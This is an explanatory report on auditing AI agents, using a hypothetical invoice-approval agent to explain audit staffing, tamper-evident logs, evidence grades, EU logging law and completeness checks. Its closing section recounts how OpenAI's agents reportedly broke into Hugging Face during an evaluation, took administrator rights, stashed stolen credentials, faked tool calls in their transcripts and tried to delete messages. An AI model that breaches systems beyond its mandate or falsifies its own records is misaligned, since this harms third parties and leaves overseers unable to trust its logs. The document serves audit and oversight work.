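Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. They rarely repeat a full audit each quarter, because it takes weeks of preparation and takes up the time of both the auditors and the people being audited. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes about six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. In continuous auditing, software runs the tests automatically as data arrives. This finds problems sooner and requires fewer meetings, but it is expensive to set up, and somebody has to check the auditing software too.

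The payables company can schedule each check separately. A program could compare the bank's list with the approvals every day at little cost. The auditors could repeat the test of supplier text whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and examine once a year how management approves new versions. However, continuous auditing is only worthwhile if it uses independent sources.

### Who does the work

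*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) was an early argument for internal audit at the companies that build the most capable models. Schuett argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and that these developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. He wrote that internal auditors could identify practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

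He also conceded that the function would slow the company down, that senior management could capture it, and that its value would depend on whether individual auditors could recognise ineffective practices. The last two problems make staffing difficult, because the people best able to recognise a fault in an AI system often built it or work with the people who did.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the work. In-house auditors know the company and can examine confidential material without taking it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of bias when they assess their own company. Engineers who join the audit team shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs the widest access to confidential data and may also want to sell the company consulting or software. Companies can change their arrangements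 over time. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, through a mixed arrangement, to a largely in-house team by 2024.

The paper favours that mixed arrangement, called co-sourcing, in which an internal chief audit executive keeps control of the plan and brings in specialists. This preference is based on professional standards and precedents, as the study did not measure which arrangement finds more faults. Co-sourcing still seems right for the payables company, because its own auditors can match payments to deliveries while a specialist designs the invoices with planted instructions. In *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, a guide from The IIA's Spanish institute, Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues warn that people with both sets of skills can be hard to hire and recommend retraining existing auditors.

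Hiring an outside specialist adds expertise but doesn't by itself produce independent evidence, because the facts may still come from the company. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example of co-sourcing that protects secrets. In that review, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence directly.

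### Access to logs, code and weights

Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends. With procedures and system documentation, an auditor can also judge whether a control's design is sensible. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors need operational information, such as interviews and incident records, to find out whether the control works, and that for technical controls they also need material such as logs, code and test results. Interviews are people's accounts of their own work, so an auditor looking for independent evidence will depend heavily on the technical material.

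That material is also the most dangerous to share. Someone who steals the weights of a highly capable model can run it without the developer's safeguards. The paper describes several ways to reduce the risk without refusing access:

- Under tiered access, general auditors read governance documents on ordinary company systems, and only technical evaluators see weights or security records.
- A clean room is an isolated workspace in which evaluators can examine material but can't copy it out. It has no outside network connection, the clipboard doesn't work, and the company logs everything they do.
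- Access can expire after a set time and allow only a limited number of queries. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, access of this kind to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

The payables company has less to protect, mainly suppliers' prices and bank details. Read-only accounts for the logs, the code and the agent's instructions would usually be enough. The company doesn't have the model's weights, which matter mainly to a specialist examining the model's internal workings.

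The auditors should run their own queries, or at least watch someone run them, because an engineer who prepares an extract can leave things out by accident. They should also ask who reads the session logs. If a clean room records every invoice an auditor opens, its logs contain the audit sample, which the team that runs the agent shouldn't see before the audit is finished. If management still refuses technical access, Gomez and colleagues advise giving only limited assurance and explaining how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

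### Rights over a rented model

A company that rents its model can give auditors only the access it has itself. The IIA recommends that management obtain the vendor's SOC report, in which an independent assessor evaluates the vendor's internal controls, and include a right to audit in the service agreement. A SOC report may help establish how well the vendor protects stored data, but it won't show whether the agent should have approved invoice number 31,207. A general right to audit may be hard to exercise against a vendor with thousands of customers. More specific rights would probably be more useful to the payables auditors.

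The auditors would want the vendor to keep its own records of the company's requests until the audit is over and deliver them directly to internal audit. They would also want a fixed model version, advance notice of any change, and a dated history of the versions that answered the company's requests. With that history, they could check the fourth claim in the table against a record outside the agent's reach, although they would still have to trust the vendor's account. They would want written permission to send invoices with planted instructions, because the vendor might otherwise mistake them for an attack.

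If a vendor refuses to provide information, the IIA's framework advises recording the gap as a risk and keeping the board informed of its consequences. In the framework's example, a vendor won't give details of its training data, biased results later appear, and the company switches to a vendor with better documentation. A company that can't easily switch can still log what it sends to the vendor and receives back, and can ask for better terms when it renews the contract.

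### When the plan becomes a reading list

A good audit plan can gradually lose its tests. Management postpones access to the logs, the specialist is busy, and the auditor requests the document that describes a control instead of testing the control. Eventually the request list contains only documents, and nobody has contacted the bank or the warehouse. The work programme is full of steps such as "confirm that a policy exists", which the agent would pass however badly it behaved.

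The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach. According to Gomez and colleagues, investigators found that the company had still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who had read only the documents might well have concluded that Equifax was managing its risks adequately.

An auditor can sometimes test a policy, rather than just read it, by looking for decisions it changed. For a developer's safety framework, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which it stopped or substantially altered a deployment. The payables auditor could look for a model version that management rejected, or an occasion when someone switched the agent off. Finding none wouldn't prove that the approval process is a formality, but it would be a good reason to ask what would lead management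 to refuse approval.

Auditors can draw some conclusions from documents alone. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous, and made useful recommendations using only documentation. Payables auditors who have only documents could likewise report on whether the controls are well designed, but not on whether they work. Before fieldwork starts, they can check their plan by crossing out every source that management, the vendor or the agent wrote, and seeing which claims they could still settle.

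## Recording what the system does, outside its control

The payables auditors can report that nobody recorded the model version during the past quarter, but they can't recreate that record now. The company has to start recording before the next quarter begins, somewhere the agent can't access.

Management should build and run the recorder, preferably with staff who don't also run the agent. Internal auditors can advise on the design, but if they operated the recorder, they would later have to audit their own work.

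### Where to record

A capture point is a place where software records an action. Capture points close to the agent give more detail about each decision, while those further away are harder for the agent and its operators to tamper with.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses | Who can alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | Whatever the agent writes about its steps and reasons | Steps the agent omits or misdescribes | The agent; engineers who administer the log |
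| The orchestration software, which passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results | The text sent to and from the model; every tool call it carries out | Actions by any other route; what a tool did with a call | The team that runs the agent; the agent, if it can run commands on the same machine |
| A gateway, a server that relays all the agent's traffic | Requests and answers as they crossed the network, including the vendor's version label | Steps inside the agent's own machine; traffic that goes around the gateway | The gateway's administrators |
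| The called tool's server, such as the purchasing database | Each query, the account that sent it, and the data returned or changed | The reason for the query; calls to other tools | The database's administrators; the agent, if its account has their rights |
| A counterparty, such as the bank | Each payment instruction and payment | Held invoices; everything that happened before the instruction | The bank's staff |

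The orchestration log is usually the easiest record to obtain. An ordinary program writes it, so a tool call recorded there normally took place. However, this program often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools, and an agent that can run commands there may be able to edit the log file.

A gateway is only useful if the agent can't bypass it. The company can enforce this with a firewall that blocks all other connections from the agent's machine. It can also store the tools' passwords on the gateway instead of giving them to the agent, so that a call by any other route fails. The gateway must also be able to read the traffic. Connections to AI vendors are encrypted, so a gateway that merely forwarded them would record little more than each message's time, destination and size. The agent should therefore connect to the gateway, which decrypts and records the request before opening its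 own connection to the vendor. Because every invoice and password passes through the gateway, it is an attractive target for attackers.

Recording at more than one point helps because each record covers some of the gaps in the others. Someone who used the forgotten pilot account to change a supplier's bank details could bypass the gateway, but the database server would still record the change. If an agent invents a tool call in its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case, the tool's server will have no matching entry.

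The bank's record is the hardest for anyone in the company to alter, but it shows only that money went to an account, not whether the goods arrived. The payables company could reasonably record at the gateway and the database server, get payment lists directly from the bank, and use the agent's log only for leads. The gateway should attach the same identifier to every message about an invoice. Otherwise, the auditor will have to match thousands of records by time and amount.

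### What each entry needs

A log entry is good enough if another auditor could use it to reconstruct the decision. According to the appliedAI Institute, the EU's AI Act provides no specific guidance on what data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists the usual contents of current logs as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. A payables auditor would also need the documents the agent looked up and the identity behind each action.

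| Field | Contents for one payables decision |
|---|---|
| Input as received | The supplier's PDF and covering e-mail, before any software extracted text from them |
| Model and configuration version | The vendor's version label, the agent's instructions and settings, and its list of tools |
| Retrieved documents | The purchase order and delivery record as they stood at that moment |
| Tool calls and results | Each query or command, the answer, and any error |
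| Output | Approve or hold, with the amount and bank account |
| Time | The time of each step, by the clock of the machine that recorded it |
| Identity | The account the agent used, and the person or department it was acting for |

Without the original PDF, an auditor can miss a misread account number. The auditor can also miss instructions to the model that a supplier has hidden in white text on a white page, because the extracted name and amount would not reveal them.

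Retrieved documents are easy to leave out of the log because they are already stored elsewhere. Suppose the agent approves an invoice for 120 chairs against an order for 100, and a week later a buyer raises the order to 120. An auditor who looks up the order in the database will conclude that the approval was correct. The log must contain a copy of the order as it was at the time of the decision, or a version number that can be used to retrieve that copy from the database.

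An agent's identity includes the legal authority it acts under, as well as its login. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not whose legal authority it acted under. The payables log could at least include a reference to the finance director's written delegation and the spending limit in force that day.

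When a clerk deals with a held invoice, the record should also cover what the clerk saw and did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight between people and AI systems, which logs of inputs and outputs don't capture. For the payables company, a useful entry would show who opened the invoice, what the agent displayed to them and what they decided.

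Each entry should also state whether the recording finished. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes measurements by a company that repeatedly read 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of these, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would accept. A gateway with a similar limit could store only the first pages of a long invoice in an entry that looked normal. Entries that are missing altogether need separate tests.

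### Making later changes detectable

An administrator of the gateway, working with a dishonest supplier, could change the amount in entry 31,207. Access controls might prevent this, but the administrator may be the person who sets them. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect the change, though it can't prevent it. Such logs usually combine several techniques that are also used in certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

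The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same 32 bytes. Changing a single digit gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Hashes catch changes that cruder checks, such as comparing lengths, miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe web measurements in which 298 pages had a different hash at a later reading, but 294 of those were exactly the same length as before. However, a hash alone doesn't stop the administrator from editing an entry, computing its new hash and overwriting the old one.

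A hash chain makes this harder because each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry's hash. Editing entry 31,207 changes its link and every later one, so the administrator has to recompute 16,794 links to reach the end of the quarter's 48,000 entries. An ordinary computer can do that in well under a second, so the chain is useful only if somebody else has a copy of the last link.

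Checking a single entry in a chain is also cumbersome, because the auditor needs the link before it and the hashes of all 16,793 later entries, about 537 kilobytes. A Merkle tree requires much less data for the same check.

With four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result. It does the same for C and D, then joins the two results and hashes them to get a single value, called the root. To check entry C, the auditor hashes it and recomputes the root using only two more values, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. If the result matches the original root, C is the entry that went into the tree.

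The extra values form an inclusion proof. A tree of up to 32,768 entries needs at most 15 hashes per proof, and each doubling of that limit adds one more. The proof for entry 31,207 out of 48,000 contains 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the gateway made ten entries per invoice, the tree would have 480,000 entries and the longest proof would have only 19 hashes (608 bytes).

The auditor also has to know that the root is the original one. The gateway signs each root, together with the time and the number of entries, using a private key. The signature proves that the company issued the root, but an administrator with access to the key could rebuild the tree around the edited entry and sign that root too. The company therefore sends each signed root to an outside witness, such as the external audit firm or a public log, as soon as the gateway produces it. The auditor then gets the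 root from the witness, and the administrator's version won't match it. Nobody, including the witness, can work out the contents of the invoices from the root.

Someone could change an entry without being detected until the next root leaves the company. With 48,000 invoices in a quarter and a daily root, about 500 entries are exposed on an average day just before the root goes out. Hourly roots would usually reduce this to well under a hundred.

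The root changes whenever the log grows, so the auditor also has to check that later versions of the log preserve the earlier ones. Suppose the witness has a root from the end of April, when the log had 16,000 entries, and another from the end of June, when it had 48,000. A consistency proof is a list of at most 17 hashes from which the auditor can compute both roots. If someone has since edited or removed any of the first 16,000 entries, no such list exists.

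A failed proof doesn't show who changed the log or what it contained before, so the company also needs a backup. The cause may be innocent, such as a mishandled move to a new server. If staff find a mistake in an entry, they should add a correction and leave the original entry unchanged.

### Attested execution

All these proofs cover an entry only from the moment it goes into the tree. If someone invents a delivery check and the software commits it to the log at once, the check's inclusion proof will still succeed. Attested execution addresses this by letting an auditor verify which program produced a record.

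The program runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner and operating system can't read or alter. When the program starts, the processor hashes the program's code and configuration and puts the hash in a report, which it signs with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor compares the hash with the one published for the approved program. The enclave also generates its own signing key, which the signed report covers. A record with a valid signature from that key must therefore have come from the approved program, unless someone has broken the enclave.

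For each record, the auditor checks the processor's report, confirms that the signing key belongs to that processor, and checks the record's signature and its inclusion and consistency proofs. Software can do these checks in a fraction of a second.

At the payables company, an enclave on the company's own servers would cover the orchestration software but not the language model, which runs on the vendor's machines. An auditor couldn't verify which model answered unless the vendor also offered attestation. An alternative called verifiable inference would provide a mathematical proof that a given model produced a given output, but Ghanem and Al-Bander don't consider it ready for production use with the largest models.

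Attestation proves which code ran, but it doesn't show whether the code works. The duplicate check that never finds a match would fail in an enclave too, even though the records of it running would be authentic. An enclave also can't determine whether the PDF it receives is a genuine invoice. Attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing, and the arrangement depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer.

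### Evidence grades

Ghanem and Al-Bander use these differences to grade evidence from 0 to 3, according to who could have altered or invented a record undetected. In their scheme, the provider supplies the agent, the operator runs it and the host owns the machines.

| Grade | Typical record | Tampering that an auditor can detect | Tampering that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | All of it |
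| 1 | A log under the provider's control | Changes by the agent | Later changes by the operator, host or provider; records the provider invents |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log with witnessed roots | Changes by the agent, and later changes by the operator, host or provider | Entries the provider invents before they go into the log |
| 3 | Records from attested execution or verifiable inference | All of the above, including invented entries | A compromise of the enclave or of the keys behind the attestation |

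The grades don't show whether the manufacturer or a very capable attacker has compromised the hardware's own keys. They also don't measure how much a record covers. For example, if the gateway cut off an invoice halfway, the signed hash of the partial invoice could still reach grade 3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander define an audit's evidence grade as the lowest grade among its "load-bearing" records, the ones its conclusions rest on. They later combine this grade with two grades for the auditor's independence. In the payables example, the monthly attestation has grade 0. The gateway's log has grade 1 while the IT department can rewrite it, and grade 2 once the gateway signs its entries and an outside witness holds the roots.

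The scheme grades the bank's payment list too low. The procedure in the paper assigns grades 2 and 3 to records that pass cryptographic checks, grade 1 to provider logs, and 0 to everything else. Applied literally, it would give a list that the auditor obtained directly from the bank a 0, the same grade as the agent's attestation. But the grades are supposed to reflect who could have tampered with the record, and neither the agent, the company nor the AI vendor can edit the bank's files. An auditor should grade such a record by that definition and give it at least as much weight as grade 2.

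The paper illustrates the grades with a hypothetical agent that checks purchases. One of the four faults it considers is an operator rewriting the agent's log of exceptions. An auditor with a witnessed log can detect this, but an auditor with provider logs can't, however independent or skilled. None of the four faults requires grade 3, though the researchers show that a fifth, invented records, would. They derived these results from their definitions of the faults and grades, and didn't test them on a real system. They suggest minimum grades of 1 for low-risk uses, 2 for high-risk uses and 3 where safety is critical, but describe these as placeholders.

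Grade 2 seems a sensible target for the payables agent's approvals. Invented approvals are still a risk, but the company can protect against them more cheaply than with an enclave, by matching approvals to warehouse scans. An invented approval for goods that never arrived would have no matching scan, and the people who run the agent don't control the warehouse's scanners.

### What the law requires

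Article 12 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the purposes are to identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and help the organisations that use it to monitor its operation. The article specifies fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

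Article 12 does not require changes to the logs to be detectable. A log that the company's engineers could rewrite without trace might satisfy its wording. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that grade 2 or above would give these logs value as evidence. They find a similar gap in the British government's 2026 risk-management toolkit for AI in the public sector, which calls for logging and for preserving material for legal review but does not require that tampering be detectable.

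As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. The Act has since been amended, so a company that plans around the six-month minimum should check the current text.

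According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

Some of these products may have fewer logging duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision under which the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 "may be limited" where certain product laws give equivalent or better protection. These include the logging requirements in Articles 12 and 19. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

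The payables agent probably isn't high-risk. The stand-alone category covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and approving suppliers' invoices doesn't obviously belong there. Its auditors would therefore have to base a finding about poor logs on Standard 14.1 and the company's own risks rather than on Article 12.

Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and is meant to support compliance with the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international text as a final draft. iTeh's *prEN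 ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on storage and retention and another on log protection and privacy. If the final protection clause requires tamper evidence, companies that follow the standard will do more than Article 12 requires. Until then, an auditor whose vendor claims to comply with either standard should ask which draft the vendor means.

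### Cost, retention and personal data

Storage is a small part of the cost. If an average invoice takes up 200 kilobytes (an invented figure), the quarter's 48,000 invoices need 9.6 gigabytes, and the hashes in the Merkle tree add only about 3 megabytes. Most of the cost is likely to be engineers' time spent rerouting the agent's traffic, protecting the signing keys and keeping the gateway running. Management also has to decide whether the agent should keep running when the gateway fails. If it does, its actions during the failure go unrecorded. For supplier payments, it's usually better to stop the agent, since few suppliers will mind an hour's delay.

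Ghanem and Al-Bander have the auditor verify only the records the auditor relies on, so the work of checking the log grows in proportion to the number of those records. For a sample of 200 approvals, the inclusion proofs would take up about 100 kilobytes.

The company can save money on the recording in the same way, by protecting only the kinds of record on which conclusions will rest. It can leave out routine messages about memory use, for example, and protect approvals, tool calls and version labels. But it has to protect every entry of those kinds, including all 48,000 approvals, because the auditor hasn't yet chosen the sample, and anyone who knew which entries lacked protection could alter those without being caught.

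Even choosing which kinds of record to protect can go wrong. Before the auditors found the forgotten pilot account, changes to suppliers' bank details might have looked like routine maintenance that needed no protection. A reasonable compromise is to hash nearly everything, since hashing takes very little computation or storage, and to reserve more resource-intensive measures, such as enclaves and long-term storage of full documents, for the records that matter most.

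A hash is of little use once the document is gone, so the company also has to decide how long to keep the contents. Six months is too short for a system that internal audit examines once a year, because about half the year's invoices could be missing when the auditors arrive. It would be safer to keep the invoices until the auditors have finished and management has dealt with their findings.

Long retention can conflict with privacy law. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that EU data-protection rules still apply to personal data processed under the AI Act. An invoice from a self-employed electrician, for example, may contain a name, home address and bank account number. The company may eventually have to delete these details, but deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log would look like tampering.

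The company can avoid this by storing the invoices separately and putting only their hashes in the log. When it deletes an invoice, the tree remains intact. A plain hash of something as short as a bank account number isn't safe, because an outsider could hash every possible number until one matched. The software should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the invoice, and delete both together.

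Another method is "crypto-shredding", which the VeritasChain Standards Organization includes in its logging specification. A company encrypts each person's data with a separate key and later destroys the key, which makes every copy of the data unreadable, including those in backups. The organisation says this is compatible with EU privacy law, but it is advertising its own product, so a company should get its own legal advice.

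Either way, nobody can reconstruct the decision after the deletion, and a dishonest manager could use a privacy request to get rid of an awkward invoice. Each deletion should therefore have its own entry in the log, with the date, the legal reason and the person who approved it. That person shouldn't work for the team that runs the agent.

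## Checking that the record is complete

Hash chains and witnessed roots let an auditor detect changes to existing entries. An action that nobody logged never enters the chain, so it leaves no gap. Entry 31,207 links to entry 31,206 whether or not the agent approved another invoice in between, and every proof still succeeds. The payables auditor therefore also has to test whether every relevant action has an entry.

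### Matching payments with approvals

To find missing entries, the auditor starts from an outside record, such as the bank's payment list, and looks for each payment in the log. To find invented entries, the auditor checks each logged approval against the bank's payment and the warehouse's scan of the delivery.

In the invented quarter, the log contains 45,600 approvals. The bank's list has 45,612 payments after the auditor splits combined transfers, adjusts for payments made in a different quarter from their approvals, and excludes payments for held invoices that clerks later released. The auditor needs to explain the 12 extra payments.

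The difference of 12 is only the minimum number of payments without an approval. Suppose the auditor matches the two lists invoice by invoice and finds 45,572 pairs. Then 40 payments have no approval and 28 approvals have no payment, though the totals still differ by 12. The 28 approvals matter too, because while a supplier may have cancelled some of the invoices, others may never have existed.

The auditor looks for the cause of each unmatched payment in records that neither the agent nor the team running it wrote. If the payments all fall within an hour when the gateway was down, the agent may well have approved them properly but the approvals went unrecorded. If two payments cite the same invoice number, the company probably paid a supplier twice. Several payments to one unfamiliar bank account would be much more worrying. The team may offer an explanation, but the auditor still needs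 to see the payment instruction and establish who authorised it.

The bank's list covers only actions that end in a payment. If the agent received an invoice and neither approved nor held it, the bank would have no record of it. To find such invoices, the auditor can check incoming messages on the mail server's list against the log's 48,000 entries, or ask suppliers which invoices they have sent.

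### Totals and serial numbers

A control total is a figure, such as a count of invoices or a sum of amounts, that two systems compute separately for what should be the same records. The comparison of 45,600 with 45,612 uses control totals. They are quick enough to compute every day, and a daily comparison shows the auditor which days to examine first.

Errors can cancel out in a total, as most of the 40 and the 28 did. Comparing the sum of the amounts as well as the count makes this less likely. Even then, comparing totals only detects errors that change them. A sum of amounts would miss a payment of the right amount to the wrong account, just as comparing lengths would have missed most of the changed pages in the web measurements that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite.

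Serial numbers can reveal missing entries if a system other than the agent assigns the numbers before the agent acts. Suppose the mail server numbers each incoming invoice, and the log goes from 31,206 to 31,208. The auditor then knows an invoice is missing from the log and can ask for it by number. If the logging software assigns the numbers as it writes, an unlogged invoice never gets a number and leaves no gap in the sequence.

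The auditor also needs to get the last sequence number from the system that issued it, because a log that stops early has no gap. Some gaps don't mean a record is missing, since many databases skip a number when a transaction fails.

### Logins and network connections

Some actions produce neither a payment nor a serial number. If the agent opens a supplier's file and reads the bank details, the supplier won't notice. But the agent needs an account, and usually a network connection, to do this. The identity system records logins, and the firewall records the time, destination and size of each connection. The auditor can compare both sets of records with the tool calls in the log.

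For example, the identity system might show nine logins by the forgotten pilot account in a quarter for which the log contains no calls from it. The auditor would then ask for the database server's record of what the account did.

The numbers seldom match exactly, because one login can cover hundreds of calls and software also opens connections to check for updates. An auditor learns more by looking for accounts, destinations and times of day that have no explanation in the log. The comparison also depends on each agent having its own credentials. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that many of its research workloads shared one credential for an internal software service. A record of that credential's use couldn't, by itself, show which workload was responsible.

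### Planted invoices

The auditor can also create test transactions and check whether they reach the log. With the finance director's permission, the auditor sets up a fictitious supplier and sends 60 invoices to the ordinary mailbox over the quarter. The invoices vary in length and format, and any payments go to an account that the company controls. The team that runs the agent doesn't get the list of test invoices.

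Suppose all 60 invoices appear in the log. If the log missed 5% of invoices at random, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the log misses fewer than about 5% of invoices like these, but that could still mean up to about 2,400 of the 48,000 invoices.

Twelve unlogged payments out of 45,612 is a failure rate of about 0.026%. At that rate, 60 planted invoices would have a 1.6% chance of revealing the problem. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to plant about 11,400 invoices and find all of them logged.

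More planted invoices might still miss the problem, because they all arrive by the route the auditor chose. If the unlogged payments came from the pilot account, invoices sent to the ordinary mailbox would never test that route. In a full reconciliation, the auditor looks for an approval to match every payment, which finds the unlogged payments without anyone having to guess how they happened. The auditor should start with reconciliation when the bank's list is available.

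Planting is most useful where there is no outside record to reconcile with the log. If the mail server deletes messages after a month, the auditor can no longer trace old invoices to the log, but can still run the same check on a small scale using their own list of planted invoices.

Auditors can also test their own matching program on a copy of the data with planted mismatches, which should include correct pairs too. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report a test's detection rate together with its false alarm rate, because a program that flags everything will detect every fault. They cite a study in which Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, tested its own testing instrument on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. By the same arithmetic as before, the true rate could still be almost 5%. A matching program with that rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms on the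 quarter's payments.

### Stating what a record covers

An entry can be present but cover less than it appears to. Certisyn also supplied the web measurements, and it excluded 82 addresses because their readings might be partial. Most of those readings were exactly as long as its software's limit, but eight came from compressed pages that the software had cut off at the limit and then decompressed, which made them longer. A search for readings of exactly the maximum length could have missed those eight.

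The 82 addresses are only 2.4% of the total, but they probably aren't typical, since a length limit affects the longest pages. A limit on invoice files would likewise affect the longest invoices, which may well be among the largest by value. Certisyn was measuring its own records, so the figures are evidence that partial readings happen but a poor guide to how often they happen elsewhere.

In the example, without a note that a reading stopped early, the reader would take part of a page for the whole. Without the original list of 3,413 addresses, the 3,331 left after the exclusions would look like a complete set, and without the reason for the exclusions, nobody could tell that they removed mainly long pages. Each record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what population it covers, and what was left out and why. Certisyn proposed this statement, and Ghanem and Al-Bander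 include it in their audit procedure.

Here is how the statements might look for three of the payables company's records, with invented details.

| Record | Did the recording finish? | Population | Left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's payment list | Yes | Payments from the euro account, 1 April to 31 July | Payments from the dollar account, which is at another bank |
| Gateway log | Not for 31 invoices that exceeded the size limit | The agent's traffic with its tools and the AI vendor, 1 April to 30 June | Two hours on 9 May, when the gateway was down |
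| Warehouse scans | Yes | Goods delivered to the main warehouse, 1 January to 30 June | Services such as cleaning, which involve no delivery |

The auditor obtained the first list directly from the bank, and nobody at the company could have altered it, but it can't support any conclusion about payments from the dollar account. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore keep the scope statement separate from the evidence grade. Under their rule that "unknown scope is not coverage", a record without a scope statement supports conclusions only about the part that was observed.

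A scope statement is a claim by whoever produced the record, and it can be wrong. To check it, the auditor can ask the company's banks for a list of every account in its name, or take the stated population and work out the exclusions again. Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that the audit report give the share of important records that have a scope statement. That figure is useful, but a high share could mean only that people have filled in a form.

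### The records of the Hugging Face incident

Investigators had to use several of these tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it.

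OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related activity in its research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

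This match is strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately. But OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals in its own records could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert led staff to signs that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service.

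METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on records that OpenAI supplied. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

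METR tested the transcripts much as an auditor would trace payments from a bank list to a log. It took a random sample of messages from the board and searched for the transcripts in which agents had written them.

The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. After a larger check, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

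With the combined set, METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. It found a probable author for six more and none for the last. METR concluded that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", because one missing author in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% of all messages having authors outside the set. METR also estimated that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity, since many had stopped early or lost some of their content when an agent's software environment restarted.

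The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the estimate of completeness. METR learned only during the last visit that agents had successfully faked some of the tool calls in their transcripts.

The board was also an imperfect outside record. The agents had written it, and agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considers significant tampering unlikely but can't rule it out. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and a sample drawn from this board would miss those messages.

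The two reports seem to disagree about whether agents altered the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts it received, including a command that returned a different word from the one it should have. OpenAI may have meant different attempts or different logs, but its report doesn't explain this. METR's claim is more specific, so an auditor should treat the transcripts as alterable until OpenAI shows otherwise.

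All the faked calls that METR found were small and obvious tests, and METR acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones. A stronger check would compare every logged call with the records of the server that received it. METR relied mainly on the board and the transcripts, so it couldn't do this systematically.

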